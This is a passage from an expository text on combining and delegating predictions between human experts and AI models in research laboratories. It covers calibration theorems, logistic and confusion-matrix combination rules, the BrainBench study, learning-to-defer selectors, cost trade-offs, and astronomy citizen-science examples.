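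Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that trusting whichever member is more confident isn't guaranteed to work, even when both are calibrated, so a laboratory can't rely on this method to avoid these estimates. They consider yes-or-no questions on which every member gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into an answer. If the rule is never less accurate than the *worst* member, whatever the questions, it must essentially always follow the same member.

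Sixteen invented questions show how a sensible rule can go wrong:

| Questions | True answer | Expert's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |

Both members are calibrated. The expert gives a 25% chance of yes to four questions, and the answer to one of them is yes. The model gives an 80% chance to fifteen, and the answer to twelve of them is yes. The expert gets 15 of the 16 questions right and the model gets 13. Following the more confident member also gets 13, because it gives the wrong answer on the first three questions. If the set also includes 16 more questions with the two members' roles swapped, each member gets 28 of the 32 right. Following the more confident member gets 26, and so does averaging the two members' probabilities.

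The model's 80% is correct on average over its fifteen questions, but the answer is no on all three questions where the expert gives 25%. Calibration is measured for each member separately, so it doesn't show how often the model is right when the expert disagrees, which a team needs to know.

The theorem has one exception, which is that the others can safely defer to a calibrated member who is completely certain, though 99% confidence isn't enough. One member could therefore make all the decisions except where the other sees an obvious error. Peng and colleagues also limit the result to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. With squared error, as in the Brier score, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse member.

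The theorem shows that a guarantee requires further information, not that teams will usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of information that have worked elsewhere: independence between the members, and data on how their predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A laboratory can't assume independence when its expert and its model have learned from the same papers, so it needs the data.

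Outcomes are the scarce part of those data. Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a scientist can easily get hundreds of forecasts from a model but has to run experiments to learn how good they are. They ask when she can be sure of gaining from the forecasts without knowing exactly how well they match the outcomes. They measure this gain against the scientist working alone, so it is augmentation rather than complementarity.

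If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she needs to know only that the forecasts track the truth by at least some minimum amount. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance $\gamma$ must satisfy

$$\gamma < \delta\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the model's forecasts and the truth $\theta$, and $\phi_H$ is her own forecast. The fraction is the share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise. If half of it is noise and $\delta$ is 0.3, the errors' covariance has to stay below 0.15. A better scientist has less noise in her forecasts, so she can tolerate less overlap. When Byun and Wilder compared people's and language models' forecasts of world events and social-science results, the errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to concentrate on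 what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

### What combination loses and what delegation has to find

Even with plenty of data, the way a team shares work can waste what its members know. Nalisnick and colleagues study this by modeling each member as sorting questions into groups and knowing how often the answer is yes in each group. A member who knows more sorts them into finer groups.

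In an invented case, a model gives each of 200 experiments a 60% probability of showing an effect. The expert can distinguish the 100 experiments in which the effect appears 90% of the time from the 100 in which it appears 30% of the time. The combination rule uses only her yes-or-no answer. Nalisnick and colleagues treat that answer as a random draw from her private probability, so she answers yes to 90 experiments in the first group and 30 in the second.

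The effect appears in 90 of those 120 experiments, so the rule's best forecast after a yes is 75%. Its best forecast after a no is 37.5%. The rule can't recover the expert's own probabilities of 90% and 30%. It gets 70% of the answers right, compared with 60% for the model alone, but a rule that had her probabilities would get 80%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best rule of this kind loses the expert's distinctions unless the model's output already contains them. A table of how often she gives each answer when yes or no is correct doesn't help, because it averages over the same groups. Asking for her probability would recover what is lost if she stated it accurately, but people often don't, so the theorems assume that she gives only an answer. Another remedy is to collect several independent judgments.

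Combining two judgments can also count the same information twice. Suppose a model has extracted everything the literature contains about a question and correctly puts the probability of a yes at 80%. An expert who has read the same literature, and who is right 80% of the time, also answers yes. A formula that assumes the two are independent multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and gives 94%, although the right figure is still 80%. In an experiment with image classifications by 145 people, making the model better calibrated did not produce the best combination. Better calibration did produce the best combination when a simulated expert saw only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, and the model saw only the image. An expert therefore adds most when she knows something that the model doesn't.

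Delegation avoids both problems, because each answer comes unaltered from one member. The difficulty is then in designing the selector, the rule that decides who answers. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a selector minimises errors only if it can tell which questions the expert is more likely than the model to get right. It doesn't need to estimate how much better she is. But if her strengths are scattered over many narrow topics, the selector has to identify them topic by topic, and one that could do this perfectly might be able to answer without her.

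Information that only the expert has makes this harder. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions about mouse behaviour. The expert is right 95% of the time for strains she has worked with, which is half of them, and 50% of the time for the rest. A selector without data on her history can use only her average of 72.5%, so it gives every question to the model and the team scores 75%. With that data, it would give her the questions about strains she has worked with, and the team would score 85%. More training on the other data can't close that gap, but in this case a laboratory could do so by recording which strains each scientist knows. Where the expert's private knowledge is hard to record, Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining her answer with the model's, because her answer reflects some of that knowledge.

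All these theorems assume that both members are calibrated for their own groups, which is hard to check in practice. Real members are likely to be less well calibrated than this. The delegation results also come from proofs, without an experiment on real experts.

### Whether the team sides with the right member

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition that requires no assumptions about calibration, bell curves or the form of the rule. Suppose the team keeps every answer on which its members agree. Its score then differs from the model's only because of overrides, where the team follows the human against the model. An override adds a correct answer if the human is right and removes one if she is wrong, so the team beats the model exactly when more than half of its overrides are right. Likewise, it beats the human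 exactly when the model is right in more than half of the cases where the team follows it against her.

Campagner and colleagues call the two conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the model is the more accurate member, only Human Correction needs checking, because a team that beats the model also beats the human. They extend the result to teams that sometimes reject an answer on which both members agree. Such a team must gain more from its corrections than it loses by rejecting answers that were right.

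They applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, doctors with AI beat both doctors alone and the AI alone. The studies show how often real teams meet the condition, but they can't really test the theorem, which is a matter of counting and would hold for any data.

In the four failures, the AI was the more accurate member and fewer than half of the overrides were right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts point to a different cause. In a study of knee scans, radiologists working alone were right on 76% of 1,548 decisions, and the simulated AI was right on 80%. Both were wrong on only 83 decisions, close to what independent errors would give. Choosing the correct answer whenever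 either had it would therefore have given about 95% accuracy, but only 77% of the final decisions were correct.

When only the radiologists had been right, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When only the AI was right, they still kept their answer in 238 of 284. Of these 440 overrides, 46% were right. The other three failures follow the same pattern, with doctors correcting the AI often enough but accepting its corrections too rarely. They kept about 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but also 59–66% of their wrong answers when it was right.

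### What a pilot sample can establish

A laboratory can check a team that works by combination or delegation without running it. The expert and the model separately answer the same questions and record their confidence, and the laboratory then applies the team's rule to these records. The questions need outcomes that neither has seen, such as unpublished results, because the model may have read the published ones. If the team works by advice, the laboratory has to run it to find out how many overrides are right.

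The same sample gives each member's accuracy, the opportunity and the excess joint error. If the opportunity is 14% in a sample of 100 questions, the true value probably lies between about 7% and 21%. If it is 14% in a sample of 400, the range narrows to about 11–17%.

A small pilot is therefore more useful for ruling a team out than for proving that it works. A rule that chooses between the two members' answers can't gain more than the opportunity, which is the share of questions that the better member gets wrong and the other gets right. If the pilot finds only 2 such questions in 100, the true opportunity is unlikely to exceed 7%. Confidence will recover only part of that, so the laboratory might reasonably stop after the pilot.

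Proving a gain takes more questions. Let $g$ be the team's true gain over the better member, and $D$ the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for paired comparisons requires about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(D-g^2)}{g^2}$$

questions. In the worked example of delegation earlier, the team raised accuracy from 80% to 85% by giving the expert the 40 questions in 100 on which the model was unsure. If the two members' errors are independent within those 40, $D$ is about 19%.

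| True gain | Share on which only one of the two is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | about 190 |
| 5 points | 19% | about 580 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,950 |

Several experts who answer the same questions don't multiply the sample, since a hard question is likely to be hard for all of them.

Few laboratories have 580 unpublished results, but they don't need an outcome for every question, because when the team and the model give the same answer, the outcome can't change the difference between their scores. In the example, they differ on about 19% of the questions, so a laboratory could collect 580 pairs of forecasts and run only about 110 experiments. This works if the laboratory already knows that the model is the better member and has fixed the rule beforehand.

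The rule must be tested on questions with known outcomes that weren't used to choose it, because a threshold that happens to suit one set of questions will look better on that set than on new ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues set their thresholds on 634 questions and tested them on another 952.

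## Combining the two judgments with a statistical rule

A pilot can show that an expert is often right where a model is wrong. The laboratory can then use a formula to combine their conflicting predictions into one answer. Yáñez and colleagues tried such a formula on predictions about neuroscience experiments and found that adding a human improved every team of models.

### The logistic rule

They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes. Each member of the team contributes one number. Its sign gives the member's choice, plus for outcome A and minus for outcome B, and its size is the member's confidence. The rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

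$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\beta_I+\beta_H x_H+\beta_M x_M$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_M$ are the signed confidences of the human and the model, and $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ are their weights. The term $\beta_I$ lets the rule favour A or B before anyone has answered, and it should be close to zero if A and B are arbitrary labels. Including a third member requires adding only one more term to the rule.

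Suppose an expert picks A with her confidence slider at 80 out of 100, and a model picks B with a perplexity difference of 0.5. If her weight is 0.02, the model's is 2, and $\beta_I$ is zero, she contributes +1.6 and the model contributes −1.0. With her slider at 30, she would contribute only +0.6.

| Expert's confidence in A | Expert's contribution | Model's contribution | Sum | Probability of A |
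|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +1.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 | 0.65 |
| 30 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The team's answer changes from A to B although both members have kept their choices.

The two weights differ so much only because one slider point is a far smaller unit than one unit of perplexity. A contribution of +1.6 multiplies the odds of A by about 5, and a contribution of −1.0 divides them by about 2.7, which leaves odds of about 1.8 to 1. The logistic rule uses past cases to estimate how much weight to give each member's confidence, whereas the calculation in the maze example assumed that both members' percentages were accurate.

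### Fitting the weights

To fit the weights, a laboratory needs both members' choices and confidences on past cases with known outcomes. Ordinary software can then run a logistic regression in seconds. The regression finds the weights that make the known outcomes as probable as possible by maximising $\sum_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the rule gives to the outcome that occurred in case $i$.

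A team member's weight reflects both its accuracy and how closely its confidence tracks its accuracy. Fitting the weights also corrects simple overconfidence. If a model doubled all its confidence values, its weight would halve and the team's answers would stay the same.

The regression fits all the weights together, so it also allows for overlap between the members. Under signal detection theory, described in the previous section, a weighted sum of this kind is the best possible rule. If the evidence of the 80% model and the 70% expert is equally noisy and their noise is independent, the expert's best weight is about 62% of the model's. If their noise has a correlation of 0.3, her best weight falls to about 40% of the model's. At a correlation of 0.62 it is zero, because her evidence then adds nothing to the model's.

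The basic rule counts confidence in strict proportion, so a slider at 80 has 16 times the influence of a slider at 5. This suits a member whose confidence is informative, but not one who is usually right and moves the slider more or less at random. For such a member, Yáñez and colleagues offer an adjustment that replaces each confidence $x$ with

$$f(x)=1+\frac{x-1}{1+\alpha|x-1|}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the confidence doesn't change. As $\alpha$ grows, every confidence value moves towards 1, until only the member's choice counts. For example, a confidence of 3 becomes about 1.67 when $\alpha$ is 1. The adjustment made no significant difference in either of the two tasks they studied. On the neuroscience task, they also tried adding terms for interactions between members, which didn't help. The basic rule for two members has only three numbers to estimate, which helps when there are few past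 cases.

The rule is too simple for specialists, because it gives an electrophysiologist who is excellent on ion channels and poor on animal behaviour the same weight on both. The laboratory could fit a separate weight for each topic, but it would then have fewer past cases from which to estimate each weight.

### The neuroscience experiment

Yáñez and colleagues reused answers that Luo and colleagues had collected for BrainBench. They used 100 cases that GPT-4 had made from 2023 articles in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In an online study, 171 neuroscientists had judged three cases each. After exclusions, 503 judgments remained, between two and nine per case. The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 chat, an open model from Meta.

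One human and three models can form 15 teams if a single member counts as a team. Seven contain only models, another seven add the human to each of these, and the last is the human alone. To test the rule on cases not used to fit it, Yáñez and colleagues removed one case with all its expert judgments, fitted the weights to the other 99, and applied the rule to the removed case. They repeated this for all 100 cases. As a check, they shuffled the predictions, and accuracy fell to roughly chance.

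All seven groups of models did better with a human than without one. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with a second model. This fits the differences in errors on BrainBench described in the first section.

The published paper shows the teams' accuracies only as points on a chart and prints no figures for them, so it gives no exact size for the gain. The supplement to the Yáñez and colleagues preprint does give the experts' accuracy at three levels of confidence:

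| Expert's confidence | Judgments | Share right | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 33) | 174 | 63.2% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Moderate (34 to 66) | 185 | 66.5% | 2.0 to 1 |
| High (above 66) | 144 | 81.9% | 4.5 to 1 |

Together these make 351 right answers out of 503, or just under 70%. A weaker member can still help the team. Suppose a model's confidence makes B three times as likely as A, and the two members' errors are independent. A highly confident expert who picks A should change the team's answer, because that choice favors A by 4.5 to 1, which outweighs the model's 3 to 1 for B, but an expert with low or moderate confidence should not.

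Yáñez and colleagues used a *t*-test to compare the seven teams that included a human with the seven that did not, and got a *p*-value below 0.0001. This makes the evidence for the gain look stronger than it is, because the test treats the 14 accuracies as independent measurements. Every team answered the same 100 cases, and the seven teams with a human all used the same 503 human judgments. If these experts happened to do well on the cases the models missed, all seven of those teams would improve together.

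The formula for paired comparisons in the previous section shows roughly how large a gain such data can detect. Suppose, as in the example there, that exactly one of the team and its better member is right on 19% of the cases. A study with 503 independent cases would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 5 points. With 100 cases, the gain would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection. This experiment falls somewhere between the two, because several experts judged each case but each model answered it only once. A small gain could therefore be luck, even though it appeared in every team.

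### Removing confidence

To test whether confidence mattered, Yáñez and colleagues set every confidence to 1, so only the choices and the weights counted. Accuracy fell overall, and teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's news item on the study, also says that a human helped on BrainBench only when the rule included confidence.

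For a human paired with one model, this loss follows from arithmetic. If every answer counts as +1 or −1, the member with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the pair gives the same answers as that member alone. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, make the same point about weighted votes between any two predictors. Three of the seven comparisons on BrainBench pair a human with one model. In the larger teams, a human who doesn't state her confidence can still help by casting the deciding vote when the models disagree.

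The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good the confidence signals were, since a pair could not have gained without them. The pairs did beat the model alone when the rule used confidence, which is more informative because it wasn't mathematically guaranteed.

Yáñez and colleagues also tried the rule on an older dataset in which 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The dataset had 1,200 photographs and more than 7,200 human judgments at each level of distortion. People beat the programs when the distortion was light, but most of the programs beat people when it was heavy. Even then, adding a human improved every team of one or two programs.

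Confidence did not help here. At the heavy level of distortion, teams with a human did equally well with and without it, and teams of programs alone did better without it. Yáñez and colleagues explain that the programs gave high probabilities to most of their answers, so their confidence added little information beyond the choice itself. The number of categories may also matter. With 16 categories, a rule can learn which member to follow for each kind of picture, so a second member can improve the team's results even without confidence. This is not possible when a question has two arbitrary options.

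A laboratory should fit the rule to its own past cases with and without the model's confidence. If the two versions do equally well, the confidence adds nothing.

### When the expert gives only an answer

Stating a confidence takes an expert extra time, and many people do it badly. Kerrigan and colleagues designed a rule that needs only her answer. It describes the human by a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer when each answer is correct. If $\varphi_{ij}$ is the chance that she answers $i$ when the truth is $j$, and $m_j$ is the model's calibrated probability for $j$, then after she answers $i$ the team's probability for $j$ is

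$$P(j\mid i, m)=\frac{\varphi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}$$

For instance, a pharmacologist predicts whether drugs will slow the growth of a cell line. She says yes to 80% of the drugs that work and to 30% of those that don't. The model gives a new drug a 40% chance of working. If she says yes, the team's probability is 0.8 × 0.4 divided by (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 64%. If she says no, it is 16%.

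A rule that uses only an expert's average accuracy gives her answer the same weight whether she is certain or guessing. On BrainBench, the experts were right about 70% of the time, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Such a rule would therefore never let an expert override a model that favours the other answer by 3 to 1, even though the experts' most confident answers were reliable enough to justify it.

On images, the method worked well without human confidence. Kerrigan and colleagues paired one human label per image with a program's probabilities and measured the share of errors:

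| Image set | Program | Human | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ordinary small photographs | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, distorted photographs | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination made about a third fewer errors than the better member on both sets, which is complementarity by a clear margin. In one image, the human mistook a bear for a dog, while the program gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. The combination raised the probability of "dog" but lowered "bear" only to 74%, because the program's confidence was fairly high and the rule included an estimate of how often people make that mistake.

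Kerrigan and colleagues report that as few as ten cases with known answers were enough to fit the rule. A table for 16 categories has 256 entries, too many for ten cases to determine alone, so the method starts by assuming that the human is as accurate as the program was on its training data, and adjusts this as cases come in. That is a sensible start when the two are similarly accurate, as they were here. A laboratory with a model that is 90% accurate and an expert who is 70% accurate would begin by trusting the expert far too much. For yes-or-no questions, the table has only two free numbers, and a few dozen past cases give a rough estimate of both.

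One version of the method needs no known answers. It estimates the true answers from the two members' predictions, uses those answers to estimate each member's reliability, then updates the answers, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This would appeal to laboratories because outcomes are expensive to obtain, but it is risky in research. If the expert and the model have both learned a false result from the same papers, they will agree on it, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that both are reliable.

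All versions assume that the human's answer and the model's probabilities are independent given the correct answer. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two image sets. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the assumption fails as the model approaches the best forecast that the available information allows. The rule still counts the human's answer as new evidence, so the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated. A stronger model therefore makes the method less trustworthy, unless the expert has information the model lacks.

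### A model of how both members reach their answers

In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues, including both of Kerrigan's co-authors, developed a fuller method using a Bayesian model, which starts with a description of how the judgments arise and works backwards from them to the likely truth. In UCI News' *UCI researchers develop hybrid human-machine framework for building smarter AI* (2022), Steyvers says that people and algorithms use "different sources of information and strategies".

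In the version that Yáñez and colleagues adapted, the human and the machine each have a score for every possible answer. The correct answer tends to have a higher score than the others, and random noise shifts all the scores. The noise in the human's scores may correlate with the noise in the machine's, and the method estimates this correlation from the data. The machine's scores are directly observable. The human's are hidden, but she usually picks the answer with the highest score and usually gives a higher confidence rating when that score is higher. For a new question, the method calculates the probability of each answer, given her choice, her rating and the machine's scores.

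The estimated correlation is useful because it indicates how much the two members' evidence overlaps. But the method is slow. In the preprint, Yáñez and colleagues report that it took 12 to 13 days to run on BrainBench, while logistic regression took seconds. Much of that time presumably went on refitting the model for each omitted case, and a laboratory that only wanted to use the model would fit it once.

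On BrainBench, the logistic rule was significantly more accurate than the Bayesian model over six two-member teams, three of which included a human. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that this gap came largely from practical details of how they applied the Bayesian model. The model only handles confidence ratings with a few levels, so they reduced the experts' 100-point slider to low, moderate and high. They also estimated its parameters from only 25 samples in each of three runs, which is few for such a method and may have made it somewhat less accurate. On the lightly distorted images, where the human ratings already had three levels, the two methods did equally well for teams with a human.

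| | Human provides | Model provides | Treatment of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic rule | Answer and confidence | Answer and any confidence signal | Fits the weights jointly |
| Confusion matrix | Answer only | Calibrated probabilities | Assumes there is none |
| Bayesian model | Answer and a rating in a few levels | A score for every answer | Estimates a correlation |

For most laboratories, the logistic rule is the best place to start. It is quick, accepts any confidence signal and needs no separate recalibration. The confusion matrix is a reasonable substitute when experts won't state their confidence or when there are very few past cases. In Kerrigan and colleagues' comparison, a form of logistic regression sometimes made slightly fewer errors but needed many more labelled cases. It had 288 numbers to fit for 16 categories, so the result doesn't show that a logistic rule with only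 three would need as many cases.

### From a computed team to a working one

In the BrainBench experiment, the experts and the models answered separately, and Yáñez and colleagues combined their answers afterwards. This avoids some common problems of teamwork, such as experts copying the model, but the result holds only for laboratories that keep the same separation. If a scientist sees the model's prediction before she records her own, her answer partly reflects the model's, and the weights from past cases no longer fit. If she can overrule the combined probability whenever she dislikes it, the laboratory is using that probability as advice instead of combining the two judgments by a rule.

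Each of the 171 experts in these teams judged only three cases, so the rule used one weight for all of them, although some were surely better than others and some used the slider more freely. A laboratory that works with the same two or three scientists could fit a weight for each and might gain more from the rule. To do this, it would need each scientist's forecasts on enough past experiments, and few laboratories keep such records.

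The weights are also specific to one model. If a laboratory replaces its model with a much more accurate one and keeps the old weights, the rule will favor the expert's judgment too often. The laboratory has to run the new model on past cases whose outcomes the model has not read, then fit the weights again.

### Stronger models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided a large gap in accuracy between the models and the scientists. They call the gap "a small margin" but also call the models "clearly superior".

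Signal detection theory shows how quickly a human partner's contribution shrinks as the model improves. The table gives the best accuracy any rule could reach by combining the model's judgments with those of an expert who is right 70% of the time.

| Model alone | Team, independent noise | Team, noise correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
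| 99% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

If the noise in the two judgments is independent, the expert has to judge about 26 questions for each additional right answer when the model is 80% accurate, and about 125 when it is 95% accurate. If the noise is correlated at 0.3, she adds almost nothing once the model is 90% accurate. Combining a typical expert's judgments with the model's is therefore unlikely to be worth her time on any test where current models score above 90%.

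Many predictions about new experiments are much harder than that. If the same bell-curve theory holds, Claude Opus 5's AUROC of 0.752 on Igoe and colleagues' biology hypotheses corresponds to being right about 68% of the time after recalibration. Adding an expert who is right 65% of the time, which is only a guess, could raise the team to about 73% if the noise in the two judgments is independent, or about 71% if it has a correlation of 0.3.

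The gain from combining the two judgments could therefore persist with 2026 models on questions they still often get wrong, if the expert is nearly as accurate as the models and has evidence they lack, such as an unpublished pilot result or long experience with a difficult animal strain.

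## Deciding case by case who makes the prediction

A laboratory that needs hundreds of predictions can't ask its one busy specialist about all of them, so delegation suits it better than combination. The result depends on the selector, the rule that decides who makes each prediction.

### From a threshold to a selector

The simplest selector is a confidence threshold, such as the 85% in the maze example. The model answers questions on which its confidence is above the threshold, and the scientist answers the rest. A laboratory can choose the threshold by checking which value would have given the team the most right answers on past questions that both the scientist and the model answered.

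A confidence threshold doesn't account for what the expert is good at. Suppose a model is 75% confident about both an experiment on ion channels and an experiment on animal behaviour. An electrophysiologist who is right 90% of the time on ion channels and 55% of the time on behaviour should make only the ion-channel prediction, but under a threshold she would get both predictions or neither.

A better selector compares the two members on each question. Let $x$ be everything the system knows about a question, $p_M(x)$ the chance that the model's answer is right, and $p_H(x)$ the chance that the expert's answer is right. The rule is

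$$r(x)=\begin{cases}1 \;(\text{the expert answers}) & \text{if } p_H(x) > p_M(x)\\ 0 \;(\text{the model answers}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the team's expected share of errors is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(x)\,(1-p_H(x)) + (1-r(x))\,(1-p_M(x))\,\bigr]$$

The rule minimises this share because it picks the member less likely to be wrong on each question. If the expert is equally accurate on every question, $p_H$ is constant and the rule becomes a threshold again.

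### Learning the rule from past answers

Nobody knows $p_M$ and $p_H$ exactly, so the system has to learn the rule from examples. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to do this with ordinary machine-learning tools. Each training example consists of a question, its correct answer and the expert's answer. The system computes a score for every possible answer and one more for an extra option, "defer". It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with the same formula that language models use for tokens. Training then minimises

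$$L = -\ln s_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $m$ is the expert's answer and $s$ is an option's share. The term $-\ln s_y$ pushes up the share of the correct answer. The other term pushes up the share of "defer", but only in cases that the expert got right. On a new question, the system chooses the option with the largest share.

Suppose the answer to one kind of yes-or-no question is yes 60% of the time, and the expert is right 70% of the time. With enough examples, the shares settle at about 35% for yes (0.6/1.7), 24% for no (0.4/1.7) and 41% for "defer" (0.7/1.7). "Defer" has the largest share, so the question goes to the expert. If she were right only half the time, "defer" would get 33% and yes 40%, so the system would answer yes itself.

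Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and the selector together so that the predictor can specialise. In their hypothetical example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of questions, and the predictor is too simple to handle both groups. A predictor trained alone does badly on both, but one trained with the selector can learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

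A laboratory that rents a language model from a company can't retrain it to suit a particular expert. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) calls it impractical to adapt a very large model to one human, and suggests choosing the human to suit the model instead. The laboratory can still fit two small regressions to its past cases, one that predicts whether the model is right and one that predicts whether the expert is right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this method finds the best rule with enough data and flexible enough estimates, but they criticise it because the predictor never adapts to the expert. That objection matters little when the laboratory couldn't retrain the model anyway.

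Both regressions should use the model's confidence as well as the topic of the question. Nalisnick and colleagues note that most systems estimate the expert's chance of being right from the question alone. They recommend adding the model's output, because the selector has to compare the expert with the model and find the point at which one becomes more likely to be right than the other.

### Adding costs and the option of running the experiment

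A laboratory has a third option that a content moderator lacks: it can run the experiment and find out. In an invented example, acting on a wrong prediction costs 20 units, running the experiment costs 5 and an expert's opinion costs 1. The experiment always gives the right answer. If the model is right with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $q$, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
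|---|---|
| Accept the model's prediction | $20(1-p)$ |
| Accept the expert's prediction | $1 + 20(1-q)$ |
| Run the experiment | 5 |

Accepting the model's prediction is cheaper than running the experiment when $p$ is above 75%. This matches an older result that Mozannar and Sontag cite: if declining to predict costs a fraction $c$ of what an error costs, a system should predict only when its confidence is above $1-c$. Here $c$ is 5/20, or 25%. When $p$ is below 75%, the laboratory should ask the expert only if she is right more than 80% of the time, because her fee uses up part of the saving from skipping the experiment. Otherwise, it should run the experiment.

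| Question | Model right | Expert right | Cost of model | Cost of expert | Cost of experiment | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug on a common cell line | 90% | 80% | 2 | 5 | 5 | Model |
| Mouse strain the expert knows | 65% | 90% | 7 | 3 | 5 | Expert |
| New mouse strain | 65% | 60% | 7 | 9 | 5 | Experiment |

When the expert is excellent, the laboratory should require higher confidence from the model. If she is right 95% of the time, her answer costs 2 on average, and the laboratory should accept the model's prediction only when its confidence is above 90%.

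The 80% line also depends on the expert's answer being final. Suppose the model is 70% sure, the expert is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. Relying on her alone would cost 6, more than the experiment. But the laboratory could accept the prediction if she agrees with the model and run the experiment if she doesn't. They would agree on 60% of questions, and the shared answer would be right 87.5% of the time. The average cost would be 4.5, made up of 1 for her opinion, 1.5 for errors and 2 for experiments. So an expert who isn't accurate enough to replace the experiment can still help the laboratory decide when to run it.

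The cost of 5 accounts only for the answer to the question, but an experiment with a surprising result can be worth much more.

### How overconfidence sends questions to the wrong place

If a laboratory is choosing only between the model and the expert, it can learn a good threshold from past results even if the model's percentages are wrong. But in the costed example, the prices fix the threshold at 75%, so the percentages have to be accurate.

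Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 40 questions but gets only 65% of them right. The laboratory accepts all 40 predictions and expects errors to cost 80. The model makes 14 errors, which cost 280. Running all 40 experiments would have cost 200. Using an expert who is right 85% of the time would have cost 160, with 40 for her opinions and 120 for her six errors.

Underconfidence also wastes money. If the model gives 70% confidence on questions where it is right 85% of the time, the laboratory pays 5 for each experiment when accepting the prediction would have cost 3 on average. Small calibration errors near the threshold do little harm. If the model gives 78% confidence and is right 72% of the time, accepting its predictions costs only 0.6 more per question than running the experiments. The laboratory loses the most when the model is very confident but often wrong,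 so a laboratory with few past results should check the model's highest confidence levels first.

The same applies to the laboratory's estimate of its expert's accuracy. If it believes she is right 85% of the time but the true figure is 70%, each question it sends her costs an average of 7 instead of the 4 it expected.

### Delegation in astronomy

Astronomers have used delegation on a large scale because telescopes produce more images than people can look at. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, tested it on Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classified galaxies by shape. They replayed the volunteers' past answers to one question, whether a galaxy is smooth and round or has features such as a disk. Each night, a program trained on the galaxies that volunteers had finished classifying. Once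 it was good enough, it classified any galaxy that it gave at least a 90% or at most a 10% probability of having features. The rest stayed with the volunteers or were left until the program improved.

| | Volunteers only | Volunteers and program |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 92 | 32 |
| Galaxies settled | 226,124 | 210,803 |
| Volunteer classifications used | 2,298,772 | 936,887 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 93.1% |
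| Share of featured galaxies found | 99.0% | 94.0% |

Together, the volunteers and the program were less accurate than the volunteers alone, but the volunteers had less than half as much work to do. The combination therefore improved speed but did not achieve complementarity. The program classified over 70,000 galaxies almost immediately, then contributed little because it was unsure about the rest.

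Part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from mistakes in the answer key, which was the majority vote of the original volunteers. The program labelled 7,060 galaxies "featured" when the majority vote had not. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that the program was right about most of them.

A team can also let a model decide some cases alone and combine its predictions with people's on the rest. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) describes a project that did this, Supernova Hunters. An image classifier scored possible supernovae from 0 to 1 and discarded everything up to 0.436. At least seven volunteers looked at each remaining image, and the team averaged the classifier's score with the share of volunteers who thought the object was real. The table shows the percentage of real objects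 that each method missed at three false alarm rates.

| False alarms allowed | Volunteers | Classifier | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |

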